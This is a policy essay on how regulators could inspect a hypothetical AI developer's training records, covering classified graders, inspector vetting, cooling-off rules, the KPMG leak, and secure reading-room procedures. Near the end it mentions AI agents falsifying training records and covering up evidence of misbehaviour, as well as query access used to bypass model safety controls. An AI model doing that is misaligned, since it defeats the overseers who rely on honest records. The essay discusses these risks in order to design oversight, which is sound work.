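Suppose the Department of War pays Ashdown to adapt its model to captured documents, and an official classifies the grader that Ashdown writes for the job. The department then lets Ashdown use the grader to train its commercial model. Ashdown must still show that every rewarded episode consisted of one response with no outside action. The logs record how many responses each episode had, but an inspector may need the grader's code to rule out a hidden call to an outside tool.

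| Inspector | What the inspector could see | Who decides | What the inspector could report |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cleared official from the domestic regulator | All the evidence for the four claims, including the grader | The department for the grader, the regulator for the rest | Everything to cleared readers; a verdict and unclassified reasons to the public |
| An allied institute | Unclassified records, and the grader if Washington agrees | Ashdown for most records, the Commerce Department for any export licence, the department for the grader | Its own findings on the unclassified records, and whatever Washington clears about the grader |
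| A rival state's team | The results of agreed checks, but not the grader | The two governments | Everything it saw to its own government; an agreed statement to the public |

The domestic inspector gets the best evidence. Vetting takes time, and the inspector must use approved equipment to take notes on the grader, but neither prevents a thorough check. The 2009 order also makes it easier to publish the result. Agencies must mark which portions of a document are classified, and if the classified part is small, they should put it in an addendum whenever practicable. The inspector could therefore write an unclassified report on Ashdown's training, with a classified addendum about the grader.

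The department might still object to publishing the verdict. It is Ashdown's customer and would be embarrassed if Ashdown had broken the law with a grader the department had paid for. The order forbids classifying information to avoid embarrassment, and an inspector who suspects this motive can challenge the decision before an impartial reviewer and then appeal to a panel drawn from several agencies. But the challenge takes place inside the government, so the public might never hear of it. If the verdict goes against Ashdown, its lawyers and experts will need clearances before they can examine the evidence about the grader.

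An allied institute would need Ashdown's permission and, for some information, the US government's as well. Britain can't compel an American company with no British business to open its records, so Ashdown could refuse. If Ashdown agreed, the institute could count the responses in each episode from the logs. To see the grader, it would also need the US government to approve disclosure to Britain, and Washington would probably forbid the institute to pass on what it learned. Close intelligence ties make approval more likely but don't guarantee it.

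If Washington refused, the institute would have to take the department's word for what the grader does, and its report should make that clear. The two governments might instead write a joint report, but it could be harder to publish than separate ones. Under the 2009 order, when another government supplies information in confidence, the United States must protect it at least as strictly as that government requires. Each side could then block publication of the other's findings.

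A rival state's inspectors would have to work without access to the grader, because anything they saw would reach their own military. The department could declassify one fact, such as whether the grader ever calls an outside tool, but the rival would have little reason to believe it. An agreement could let both sides examine a program that would then search the code and return a yes or no. The rival would still need to know that the program had searched the real grader, much as a warhead inspector needs to know that a sealed container holds a real warhead. Ashdown might also need an export licence to show the inspectors unclassified technology.

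Arms control agreements have sometimes given a rival government information that was withheld from the public. Under New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, the two governments gave each other detailed data about individual weapons and bases but generally published only totals. An AI agreement could likewise leave citizens knowing less about their own country's companies than a foreign government does.

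### What the public can conclude from a secret inspection

Suppose the regulator announces that Ashdown passed. How much this should reassure someone depends on how likely Ashdown would have been to pass if it had broken the rule. Let p be the chance, before the inspection, that Ashdown complied. Let a be the chance that a compliant developer is declared to have passed, and b the chance that a violator is. After the announcement, the chance that Ashdown complied is

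pa / [pa + (1 − p)b]

Take p = 0.5 and a = 0.95. An official who has read the evidence and knows the inspectors might put b at 0.1, which gives a 90 per cent chance that Ashdown complied. A member of the public can't tell whether the inspectors opened the right files or whether someone softened their findings. That person might reasonably put b at 0.6, which gives only a 61 per cent chance from the same verdict.

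The regulator would lower the public's estimate of b by publishing its definitions and its standard for passing. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret* compares this to banking, where outside auditors need to know how regulators define a violation. The regulator could also test its inspectors on records with planted violations and publish how many they missed, without revealing anyone's recipe.

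A second inspector would also help. If an allied institute also passed Ashdown, and the public thought the institute would pass a violator only 30 per cent of the time, the 61 per cent would rise to about 83 per cent. This assumes the two inspectors make mistakes independently. If both relied on the same logs, one forged log could fool both, and the second verdict would add much less.

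## Choosing, vetting and binding the inspectors

Ashdown won't want to show its reward code to someone who might work for a competitor next year, and the public won't trust a verdict from someone who hopes to work for Ashdown. The regulator therefore needs inspectors who are both skilled and hard to tempt. But an engineer who can spot a tool call hidden in a grader could probably also write a better grader, so the people who can read a training recipe are the ones competitors most want to hire.

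Hiring generalists wouldn't solve this. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because only someone with that expertise can audit the work. For Ashdown, that means people who have built data filters, designed rewards and run training clusters.

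### Four kinds of inspector

| Candidate | Skill | Independence | Pay | Exposure to hiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government staff | Good with evidence; few have trained large models | No income from developers, but open to political pressure | Public salaries | High for engineers |
| Accredited audit firm | Good with records and controls, weaker on training code | The inspected company is usually the client | Commercial fees | Moderate |
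| Nonprofit evaluator | Usually the most experienced with models | Relies on donors, and on developers for access | Mostly grants | Very high |
| International body | Depends on whom member states send | No single government controls it | Member states' contributions | High, and home governments may want the secrets too |

The Trade Secrets Act already applies to US federal officials, but their general pay scale stops at roughly $200,000, and an official who can read reward code could earn far more elsewhere. Accounts of the White House asking the US testing centre for informal reports suggest that officials may also face pressure from their own government.

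Audit firms are used to comparing records with a declaration and keeping clients' secrets, so they would be good at checking Ashdown's job register. They would have more trouble checking its grader. Desai, who runs such a firm, accepts that auditors understand controls and evidence, that technical evaluators understand how models behave, and that neither is qualified to assess everything. She also warns about firms that helped design the controls they are checking.

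Nonprofit evaluators know the most about models but often have close ties to the industry. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticises the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, for its members' links to AI companies through donors and former staff. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have also been attacked for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much of the work on AI risk. Funding from people who fear AI could bias an evaluator against a developer, and the hope of a job there could bias it the other way.

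A developer might try to buy its inspector. In November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, as one of four outside assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

No international body inspects AI training yet. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons is a useful model because its inspectors visit commercial chemical plants. A state can refuse an individual inspector in advance, and staff sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the organisation isn't liable if a staff member breaches confidentiality. An AI body could copy these rules, but it would have to recruit from the few countries with enough experienced engineers.

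Ashdown's case is domestic, so the regulator could put two of its own officials in charge, hire an auditor to check the job register, and borrow two engineers from nonprofit evaluators to examine the code and reward logs. All five should work under the regulator's contract so that the same rules bind them.

### The KPMG leak

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects accounting firms' audits of companies listed in the United States. It keeps its choice of audits secret until shortly before an inspection, so that firms can't tidy up the files. In its 2013 inspections, it found deficiencies in 23 of 50 KPMG audits. KPMG then started hiring the PCAOB's staff.

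The SEC's *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019), an order whose facts KPMG admitted, describes how Brian Sweet, who had worked on the PCAOB team inspecting KPMG, copied confidential files to a personal hard drive in April 2015 and left to become a KPMG partner. The files included the list of KPMG audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect that year and its criteria for choosing them. Sweet testified that on his second day, a senior partner told him to remember where his paycheck came from. His pay had more than doubled, from about $240,000 to $525,000, according to POGO's *How Accountants Took Washington’s Revolving Door to a Criminal Extreme*, an investigation by a US watchdog group.

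Cynthia Holder, a PCAOB inspector who wanted to follow Sweet to KPMG, sent him confidential information that May and June. According to *Former PCAOB Inspections Leader And KPMG Executive Director Sentenced* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York), she also kept working on KPMG inspections while seeking a job there, which broke PCAOB rules. Sweet testified that she asked him whether to report a possible problem with one KPMG audit, and that he advised her not to. KPMG hired her in August.

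The most damaging leaks came from Jeffrey Wada, who was still at the PCAOB. On 28 March 2016, shortly after the PCAOB passed him over for promotion, he read Holder the names of 13 KPMG clients due for inspection. KPMG had already issued its reports on those clients but could still edit the working papers, and a small group secretly reviewed seven of the audits. KPMG's inspection results improved sharply. The PCAOB later inspected audits of ten other banks as replacements and found deficiencies in six.

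Wada passed on more lists in January and February 2017 and sent Holder his résumé. This time a KPMG partner who had received an early warning became suspicious and reported it.

Ashdown would be more worried that Sweet, a former inspector, gave one firm's private information to its competitor. In April 2016 he sent a colleague the PCAOB's confidential comments on another firm's audit of a Spanish bank, to help KPMG win a different Spanish bank's business.

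The SEC announced civil charges on 22 January 2018 in *Six Accountants Charged with Using Leaked Confidential PCAOB Data* (2018), and prosecutors filed criminal charges the same day. In June 2019 KPMG agreed to pay a $50 million penalty, which also covered cheating on training exams, according to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019). Holder got eight months in prison. According to *2nd Circ Drops Fraud Charges Against Ex KPMG Exec*, Wada got nine months, and David Middendorf, a senior KPMG partner, got a year and a day.

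None of the criminal convictions lasted. Prosecutors had relied on the wire fraud law, which covers theft of property. In 2022 an appeals court held in another case that advance information about a planned regulation wasn't the government's property. Prosecutors then conceded that they hadn't proved the inspection lists were property either, according to the Auditor Liability Bulletin's *Second Circuit Remands Appeals of Former PCAOB Inspection Leader* (2023). Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* (2024) reports that Holder had already served her sentence when a judge threw out her convictions in March 2024.

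### What cooling-off periods can do

A cooling-off period limits the work an inspector can do for a time after leaving. Under the PCAOB's *Ethics Code* (2003), former professional staff can't represent anyone before the board for a year, and current staff must disclose talks with a prospective employer and withdraw from matters that directly affect it. These rules didn't stop Sweet from moving straight to KPMG. After the leak, the PCAOB barred senior staff for a year from seeking jobs at the firms they inspected (Haggerty, 2018, *PCAOB imposes one-year revolving door ban after alleged KPMG leak*). A new chairman was already reviewing that ban in January 2018.

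A one-year ban would have kept Sweet out of KPMG until the 2015 list was useless. His KPMG supervisor testified to having told him that his knowledge would lose value as the PCAOB's staff and concerns changed. But a ban might not have stopped Wada, who leaked from inside the PCAOB while hoping for a job at KPMG. Wada could open the schedule of KPMG inspections although he wasn't assigned to them, so the PCAOB also needed tighter control over who could see its files.

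Ashdown's regulator can estimate whether a paid cooling-off year is worth the cost. Suppose it pays a departing inspector $300,000 to stay away from AI developers for a year. If one of Ashdown's methods would save a large laboratory $80 million now but only $40 million in a year, the delay cuts the laboratory's gain by $40 million. The payment is worthwhile if the chance that the inspector would otherwise take the method there is more than 0.75 per cent ($300,000 divided by $40 million). For a competitor of Ashdown's size, the savings might be $4.8 million now and $2.4 million in a year, and the chance would have to exceed 12.5 per cent. The calculation treats the competitor's gain as the harm and assumes that the inspector obeys the ban.

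US law already bars senior bank examiners, for a year after they leave the job, from working for a bank they recently examined. A private evaluator may not be able to impose a similar ban by contract, because California, where many AI companies and evaluators are based, refuses to enforce most agreements that keep people from taking a job. So the regulator might need a statute that applies to the inspectors, the companies that want to hire them, or both.

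Long bans can also leave the regulator with too few inspectors. POGO estimated from LinkedIn profiles that more than 40 per cent of the PCAOB's employees in November 2019 had worked for one of the four largest accounting firms. Excluding them all would have deprived the board of much of its expertise. Its code instead bars new professional staff, for their first 12 months, from decisions that could significantly affect a recent former employer.

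Suppose 300 people could judge Ashdown's grader. If half have worked for a competitor in the past two years, and two-thirds of the rest would refuse a one-year ban, 50 remain. The regulator still has to find out which of them are available and which own shares in AI companies.

### Limiting what an inspector learns

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has published the confidentiality measures it was using in February 2026. It sorts information into six levels, from public to internally siloed. Staff put the level in the names of documents and chat channels so nobody has to remember it. The system blocks outside sharing of a document unless staff have marked it as shareable.

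When a developer gives METR access to an unreleased model, METR generates an animal codename such as "playful-panda". Staff use the codename even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is, and refer to the developer as the "playful-panda lab". Only the researchers evaluating the model can generate or read its answers. They work in secret copies of METR's code, so other staff can't learn about the model from changes to the shared version.

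METR checks new employees' backgrounds and references, then trains each one individually. In live mock questioning, employees practise responding to sensitive questions. They also learn about less obvious ways information can leak, such as a revealing calendar entry on a meeting-room display or telling someone that METR does *not* have access to a model. METR logs slips and near misses, reviews what went wrong, and praises people who handle secrets carefully.

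METR staff log in with phishing-resistant credentials, mostly from approved devices, and can run only approved software on the organization's computers. Automated monitoring checks for unusual access and escalates alerts that remain unresolved for 12 hours. METR commissions or conducts security tests and audits at least once a year.

Ashdown's regulator could copy most of this. Codenames would do little to hide Ashdown's identity from its own inspectors, but they would help if a document reached the wrong person. Dividing the work so that each inspector sees only what their task requires would help more. The auditor checking the job register doesn't need to open the grader, and an engineer who has never seen a data filter can't take it to a competitor. METR says its confidentiality measures mainly address leaks in conversation and through its systems, though limiting who knows what also reduces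 the insider threat. An inspector who has seen a reward design could still remember it after changing jobs.

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported in October, citing people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI feared evaluators working inside their offices could take proprietary information to rivals. The measures under discussion included having lab employees observe the evaluators and barring evaluators from working inside two labs at once.

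An observer might notice an inspector copying a file but can't stop the inspector from remembering its contents. The observer could also learn what the inspectors are looking for, and Ashdown's engineers might speak less freely with a colleague in the room. Ashdown should therefore choose an observer from its security staff. The observer would check that the inspectors stay within the agreed limits, but would not read their screens or sit in on interviews.

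The ban on working at two laboratories at once is easier to justify, although an evaluator could still move to the second laboratory a week after finishing at the first. The ban should apply to individuals. METR published an assessment of Anthropic in November 2026, the same month that OpenAI announced METR as an assessor. If the ban had covered whole organisations, METR could have been forced to choose between the two companies instead of just assigning a separate team to each.

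### Conflicts and investments

The AI Evaluator Forum's standard includes a question on whether evaluation staff simultaneously work for the developer or its direct competitors. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) points out that this does not cover recent jobs, past consulting or pending offers. In METR's assessment of Anthropic, the correct answer to the question was "No", even though one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, according to the assessment's own disclosures cited by Bak-Coleman. By comparison, the journal PNAS treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

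An inspector's ties to a developer's competitors matter too. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, before OpenAI chose Goodfire as an assessor. Bak-Coleman found no public evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire, but noted that the standard wouldn't expressly bar a competitor from controlling an evaluator. Ashdown's regulator could adapt a rule from US heart associations that lets someone with a tie to a competing product join the discussion of a guideline but not vote on the recommendations affected.

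Disclosure lets readers judge a conflict, but the inspector still has a reason to please a future employer. Inspectors should therefore stop work on the case as soon as job talks begin. Holder ignored such a rule, so Ashdown should also have to report the talks, since the employer always knows about them.

Working closely with a company's staff can also make an inspector less critical. The law professor Lilian Edwards told Krywko that embedding auditors was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* nevertheless recommends continuous assessments, since an occasional visit can miss a lot. If the regulator returns to Ashdown every year, it could replace half the team each time, so that some inspectors know the records and others have no ties to the staff.

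The rules on investments can be stricter, because an inspector can give up shares without giving up a career. An inspector who knew that Ashdown was about to fail could profit by buying shares in its competitors. The PCAOB forbids its staff to hold any financial interest in an accounting firm, and requires professional staff to disclose their own, their spouses' and their dependants' holdings in companies within its remit. Ashdown's regulator should ban inspectors from holding shares in individual AI companies but allow diversified funds, since almost any broad fund now holds AI companies. The ban should also cover prediction markets, which METR lists among the places where staff could accidentally reveal inside knowledge.

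### Liability and insurance

An inspector who steals Ashdown's filter code for a competitor could face up to ten years in prison under the federal law against trade secret theft. The KPMG case suggests that the regulator's inspection plan has less protection, because a court might not consider it property. A statute should make leaking either the code or the plan a crime, without requiring prosecutors to prove that what leaked was property.

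Ashdown could also sue an inspector for breach of contract, but no ordinary employee could pay for an $80 million loss. Someone tempted by a large enough offer might not worry about damages. Unlimited liability is more likely to affect honest inspectors, who can't be sure a court will agree with them about what counts as secret.

Suppose an inspector wants to write a sentence reporting that Ashdown's grader called an outside tool, and thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that a court would find it revealed a secret worth $80 million. The expected cost of writing the sentence is $1.6 million, so a sensible inspector would leave it out or make it too vague to be useful. Capping the inspector's liability at $10 million would still leave an expected cost of $200,000. The inspector would be free to write the sentence if the contract removed all liability for text that a neutral reviewer had cleared.

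Liability can also bias inspectors towards one verdict. If Ashdown can sue over a mistaken finding of a violation but nobody can sue over a mistaken pass, a nervous inspector will pass Ashdown. The regulator could waive claims over honest mistakes of either kind, and check the inspectors' accuracy by having a second team repeat some of the work.

The inspector's organisation should be liable for careless leaks up to a cap, and carry insurance for that amount. A $10 million cap would be about twice what a firm repeating Ashdown's run could save with the method in the earlier example, but far below what a large laboratory could save. Ashdown would bear any loss above the cap. Without a cap, few nonprofits could accept the work, and the regulator might have only the largest audit firms to choose from. Insurers usually exclude deliberate wrongdoing. They may also charge a lot at first because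 they have few past claims to base a price on.

No agreement should stop an inspector from reporting a crime. US law protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of the law. The contract should repeat that protection, because an inspector who is afraid to report may read only the contract.

### Who pays and who selects

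In current voluntary assessments, the developer usually chooses the assessor. Experts told Reuters that this threatened the evaluators' independence. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project for which the nonprofit takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI must also approve each team member and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A developer has good reason to check people who will see its secrets, but it could also use the checks to keep out its toughest critics.

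The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks that evaluators have no other significant business with the developer and accept no reward that depends on their findings. These conditions are sensible, but even an evaluator that refuses payment isn't fully independent, because the developer decides whom to invite back. An evaluator that wants to return next year has a reason not to offend the developer, and Bak-Coleman notes that the Forum's standard can't address this.

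Desai complains that the White House accord doesn't specify who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. She recommends minimum qualifications, disclosure of business ties before work begins, independent quality reviews and, where appropriate, accreditation. Her own firm would probably gain customers from such rules. But the accord does have these gaps, and a regulator could fill them without reserving the work for firms like hers.

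Pollution audits provide some evidence for not letting companies choose their own inspectors. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them fixed fees from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely than auditors under the usual system to falsely report that a factory met the limits. The factories also reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much random assignment would achieve alone.

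Ashdown's regulator could charge every developer a fee based on its training compute and pay the inspectors from that fund. Smaller developers would pay less, and Ashdown couldn't cut the inspectors' pay after a bad result.

### Terms for Ashdown's inspectors

| Subject | What the inspectors accept | What Ashdown or the regulator accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Background and reference checks | The regulator draws eight names at random from a qualified list. Ashdown may reject two without a reason, and others only for a conflict that a neutral reviewer confirms |
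| Past ties | They declare jobs, consulting, funding and family ties involving AI developers in the past four years. Nobody who worked for Ashdown or a competitor in the past two years reads the filters or reward code | Ashdown declares its own dealings with the candidates and their employers |
| Job talks | They report any approach from an AI developer within two working days and stop work on the case if talks begin | Ashdown offers them no work until a year after the verdict |
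| Later work | After the verdict, those who read the filters or reward code take no work with AI developers for 12 months. For those who saw only the job register, the ban lasts three months | The regulator makes up any pay they lose because of the ban |
| Investments | They hold no individual AI shares and place no bets on AI companies until six months after the verdict | The regulator checks their holdings and those of spouses and dependants |
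| Access | They open only the files for their assigned claims and inspect no other developer at the same time | The regulator logs every file they open and reviews every slip |
| Liability | They are fully liable for deliberate leaks | The inspector's employer covers careless leaks up to $10 million. Ashdown waives claims over honest mistakes in findings and over text that the neutral reviewer has cleared |

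The regulator may not find enough people who meet all of these terms. The PCAOB allows exceptions to its code if staff request them in writing, and it generally makes them public. Ashdown's regulator could do the same, starting with the two-year rule on past employment. For example, it could let an engineer who left a competitor 18 months ago read the grader alongside a colleague with no such tie. It shouldn't relax the rules on job talks or deliberate leaks, because an inspector who can't accept those is unsuitable, even if their skills are scarce.

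## Running an inspection on the developer's premises

Once the inspectors have signed their contracts, it is safer for the regulator to send them to Ashdown's premises than to have Ashdown send over the records. The regulator then never holds a copy that someone could steal or demand in a lawsuit.

Managed access is the arms control term for inspection under agreed limits on what inspectors may see, copy and take away. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has detailed rules for it. An inspected state may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers, but it must then make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it hides is unrelated to the suspected violation. These rules apply to challenge inspections, which one state can demand of another at short notice. No state had demanded one by 2025, so the rules have had little testing outside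 practice exercises. The convention's routine inspections of chemical plants have a much longer record.

AI companies have only recently begun to let outside evaluators work in their offices. Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards yet existed for what these evaluators should see or how they should report it. A month later, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. OpenAI gives its evaluators less access. Transluce says its access there isn't comparable to an employee's, and Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI has fallen short of its chief executive's pledge.

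Most of these projects investigate how models behave, which is more open-ended than checking a declaration. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify the developer's claims, which is closer to Ashdown's inspection.

### The briefing and the scope

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, plant staff use maps to brief inspectors on arrival, and the briefing can last at most three hours. Without a time limit, a host could use up much of the visit on a guided tour of whatever it wanted to show. Ashdown's briefing should cover the job register, the storage systems and where each kind of record is kept.

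Ashdown should freeze a read-only copy of its records before the briefing starts. During a challenge inspection, inspectors can monitor the exits and check departing vehicles while the two sides are still negotiating access to the buildings. The frozen copy similarly prevents Ashdown from quietly removing a file while its lawyers discuss whether to show it.

The two sides then sign a short scope document that lists, for each of the four claims, the relevant records and the inspectors who may open them. The convention's Confidentiality Annex lets a state point out equipment, documents and areas that it considers sensitive and unrelated to the inspection. Ashdown could mark most of its data filters this way. An inspector who wanted to open a marked file would have to explain which claim it relates to.

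METR's October 2026 specification proposes broader access for evaluators of unreleased models, covering internal transcripts (including transcripts from training), checkpoints and token volume. Each would help check Ashdown's declaration. Transcripts show whether an episode had one response or many, and checkpoints help trace the deployed weights back through training. Token volume helps check whether the transcripts are complete. If the cluster's counters show that models generated 1.1 billion tokens during reinforcement learning, but the transcripts contain only 0.8 billion, Ashdown would have to account for the other 0.3 billion.

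Earlier checkpoints matter because a finished model may show no sign of what happened during development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes this argument about safety incidents, some of which arose long before the company involved had a final model to test.

Full transcripts would also expose Ashdown's tasks and much of its reward design, so a program should search every transcript while people read only some.

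### Choosing files at random

The convention's term for partial inspection is random selective access. The host asks the inspectors to choose a given number or percentage of buildings to inspect. The host can apply the same method to a building's contents. The host limits how much the inspectors see but does not control which part.

If k of Ashdown's N training episodes broke the rule and the inspectors read n of them at random, their chance of finding at least one violation is about

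1 − (1 − n/N)ᵏ

If the inspectors read 200 of the 50,000 episodes, they would almost certainly notice if 5 per cent of the episodes broke the rule. If only 40 episodes broke it, they would have a 15 per cent chance of finding any of them. Raising that chance to 95 per cent would mean reading about 3,600 episodes and exposing 7 per cent of Ashdown's tasks.

The regulator might accept the risk of missing 40 episodes, because training on so few probably wouldn't teach a model much. The program can find rare violations with less work than manual reading, provided that the records haven't been falsified and the program recognises tool calls correctly. When inspectors read 200 episodes in full, they are mainly testing the program.

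Neither side should control the draw. The two sides could each seal a number in an envelope, then open the envelopes together and use the sum to seed an agreed random-number generator. The inspectors also need to choose some files themselves, for example from a job that crashed at a suspicious moment. If they mix 50 such choices with 150 random ones, Ashdown can't easily tell which files worried them.

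### The reading room

US courts have long let one side's experts read the other side's code. The federal court for northern California publishes a model protective order for patent and trade secret cases. Under its terms, the code's owner provides a secured computer in a secured room, with no connection to the internet or other machines. The other side's experts can read and search the code but can't copy it onto any device. The owner may watch them, but only to make sure that nobody records or removes anything.

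The experts may ask for paper copies of limited portions of the code that they reasonably need for court filings, expert reports or testimony. They can't print it just to read it elsewhere. The owner numbers the pages and can challenge a request that seems excessive. The experts' side records everyone who has inspected the code. Orders in particular cases often add a page limit and forbid copying lines of code into notes.

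Ashdown could adopt nearly all of this. Inspectors would leave their phones outside and write in numbered notebooks that stay in a safe overnight. They could record file numbers, line numbers and conclusions, but not reward values or passages of code. At the end, a neutral reviewer rather than an Ashdown employee would check the notebooks for secrets, because reading them would show Ashdown how the inspectors work.

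The chemical weapons rules offer a good method for making the few copies that inspectors need. When inspectors want a photograph, the host takes it. The inspectors decide whether it shows what they asked for and can require another if it doesn't, and each side keeps a copy. Ashdown could print or capture an extract the same way, so no inspector would need a camera and neither side could later dispute what the extract contained.

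If the inspected company runs the machines, it can erase the inspectors' work, as happened in a lawsuit against OpenAI. The New York Times and other newspapers were suing over the use of their articles in training, and OpenAI let the newspapers' experts search its training data on two virtual machines. The newspapers told the court that they had spent more than 150 hours searching since the start of November 2024. On 14 November, OpenAI engineers erased the programs and search results on one machine. OpenAI recovered much of the material, but without the original folder structure and file names, so the newspapers couldn't use it to show where their articles had gone into the models. They said they had to redo a week's work.

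The newspapers said they had no reason to think the erasure was deliberate. OpenAI replied that the newspapers had asked for a change to the machine's settings, that the change had affected a drive meant for temporary storage, and that it didn't believe any files had been lost. An inspector would face the same problem whichever account is right. Ashdown's agreement should require both sides to approve any change to the machines. It should also require that the inspectors' work be copied each evening in encrypted form and kept in a safe on the premises, with the regulator holding the decryption key. The inspectors could then recover their work without taking any of Ashdown's data out of the building.

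### When the developer refuses access

Some requests will go beyond the agreed scope. For example, an inspector who finds that a grader calls an unfamiliar program will want to see that program, and Ashdown may say it contains another product's secrets.

Transluce has published its procedure for such disputes at OpenAI. Transluce's staff can request more access as they work, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Disagreements go to a contact at the company, then to executives and an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce will report what it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions. This is reasonable for a voluntary project, but everyone who can overrule a refusal belongs to OpenAI or its foundation.

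A regulator needs a stronger rule. The chemical weapons inspectors' procedure lets the host answer the question another way, for example by lifting part of a cover or letting inspectors look into a room from the doorway. If the question remains open, the inspectors notify their headquarters immediately and include it in their report. Ashdown could likewise show which files the disputed program can access, or let inspectors read the program with the unrelated functions hidden.

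If that doesn't settle the matter, a neutral reviewer should look at the disputed file and decide within three working days. Meanwhile, the file stays in the frozen copy. If Ashdown refuses to follow the decision, the inspectors should record the claim as unproven. They shouldn't treat the refusal as proof of a violation, since Ashdown might be protecting a customer, but they shouldn't treat it as compliance either, because then any developer could pass by withholding a file that shows a violation.

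### The Huawei centre

Britain has tried a more thorough kind of code inspection. In 2010 the Chinese company Huawei opened a centre in Banbury to examine the equipment it sold to British telephone networks. Huawei paid for the centre and employed its staff, but the staff held high-level British security clearances. From 2014 a board chaired by a senior official from the intelligence agency GCHQ oversaw their work.

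The staff found many flaws. In its 2019 report, the board described one product that contained 70 full copies of four different versions of the same security library. A more basic problem was that the centre couldn't reliably reproduce the binaries in use, the files that machines run, when it tried to build them from Huawei's source code. The board therefore couldn't be sure that the code its experts had reviewed was the code running in British networks, and it offered only limited assurance. It attributed the problem to poor engineering rather than deceit.

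An inspector must confirm that what Ashdown shows is what it ran. If Ashdown trained a model with a different grader, finding no faults in the one it shows proves nothing about that model. Years of access by cleared specialists hadn't closed that gap, and two weeks in Ashdown's reading room wouldn't either.

The inspectors can make some of these checks by hand. When a training job starts, the cluster's scheduler can record a fingerprint of each file the job uses. The inspectors pick 30 jobs at random and compare those fingerprints with the files in the reading room. They should take the files from Ashdown's backups, since someone could have tidied a folder prepared for visitors. They can also ask an engineer what the grader in a particular job did and compare the answer with the code. The chemical weapons rules let inspectors interview plant staff in the presence of the host's representatives.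 Ashdown's engineers would probably speak more freely without a company representative present, so Ashdown should agree not to send one.

All these checks rely on records that Ashdown controls. It could have written false fingerprints from the start, and re-running samples of the training is a better way to catch that. AI agents could also falsify records if Ashdown lets them run its training jobs. METR warned in October that AIs are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and recommended treating the tools that record their activity as critical to security. Ashdown should therefore keep its fingerprint log where neither its agents nor the engineers running the jobs can alter it.

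### Matching safeguards to access

Different records need different safeguards. Hurel and colleagues, writing for the British think tank RUSI, rate a risk as high when a type of access is one of the main ways to carry out an attack and the attack would be much harder without it. The table applies some of their ratings and safeguards to Ashdown.

| What the inspectors use | Type of access in RUSI's matrix | Risks rated high | Safeguards |
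|---|---|---|---|
| Reward code, data filters, training logs | Training data | Capability reconstruction, accidental exposure | Approval for each file, secure reading room, security training |
| Checkpoints | Reading model internals | Model theft, accidental exposure | Machine that can't export files, session logs |
| Job scheduler and cluster records | Computing infrastructure | Stolen credentials, access that continues too long | Hardware security keys, logins that expire automatically |
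| The model, through prompts | Queries | Bypassing the model's safety controls | Short testing period, agreed rules for reporting flaws |
| Tools for changing the weights | Writing to model internals | Model manipulation, safety bypass, harmful use, access that continues too long | Refuse it, since none of the four claims requires it |

Capability reconstruction means learning enough about the training process to build a similar model. It is Ashdown's main worry, and the matrix rates it high only for access to training data. The matrix rates this risk low for querying the model, although querying can help someone copy the model by distillation. If inspectors can answer a question about the declaration by prompting the model, Ashdown should prefer that to opening a training file.

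The ratings are informed judgements, based partly on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts. Google supported the project. Hurel and colleagues left out inspections by government regulators, who may have the legal power to demand more access and a duty to keep more records. Ashdown should therefore use the matrix as a checklist and rely on its own estimates of how much harm each leak would do.

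Even careful evaluators can have their credentials stolen. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, and that it had later detected systematic probing of its public-facing systems. The key was for public models, and METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. An inspector's login would be much less useful to a thief if it worked only in Ashdown's reading room and only during the visit.

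### What an inspector can remember

None of these controls can stop inspectors from remembering what they see. A few training settings are easy to memorise. Nobody is likely to memorise 3,000 lines of filter code, but an expert may remember the idea behind them and write new code at home.

The problem is worse with skilled inspectors, because they can remember more of what they read. In a 1981 experiment, Katherine McKeithen and colleagues asked people with different levels of programming experience to recall a short program. Experts remembered much more than beginners, but most of that advantage disappeared when the researchers scrambled the lines, which suggests that the experts had been remembering how the program worked.

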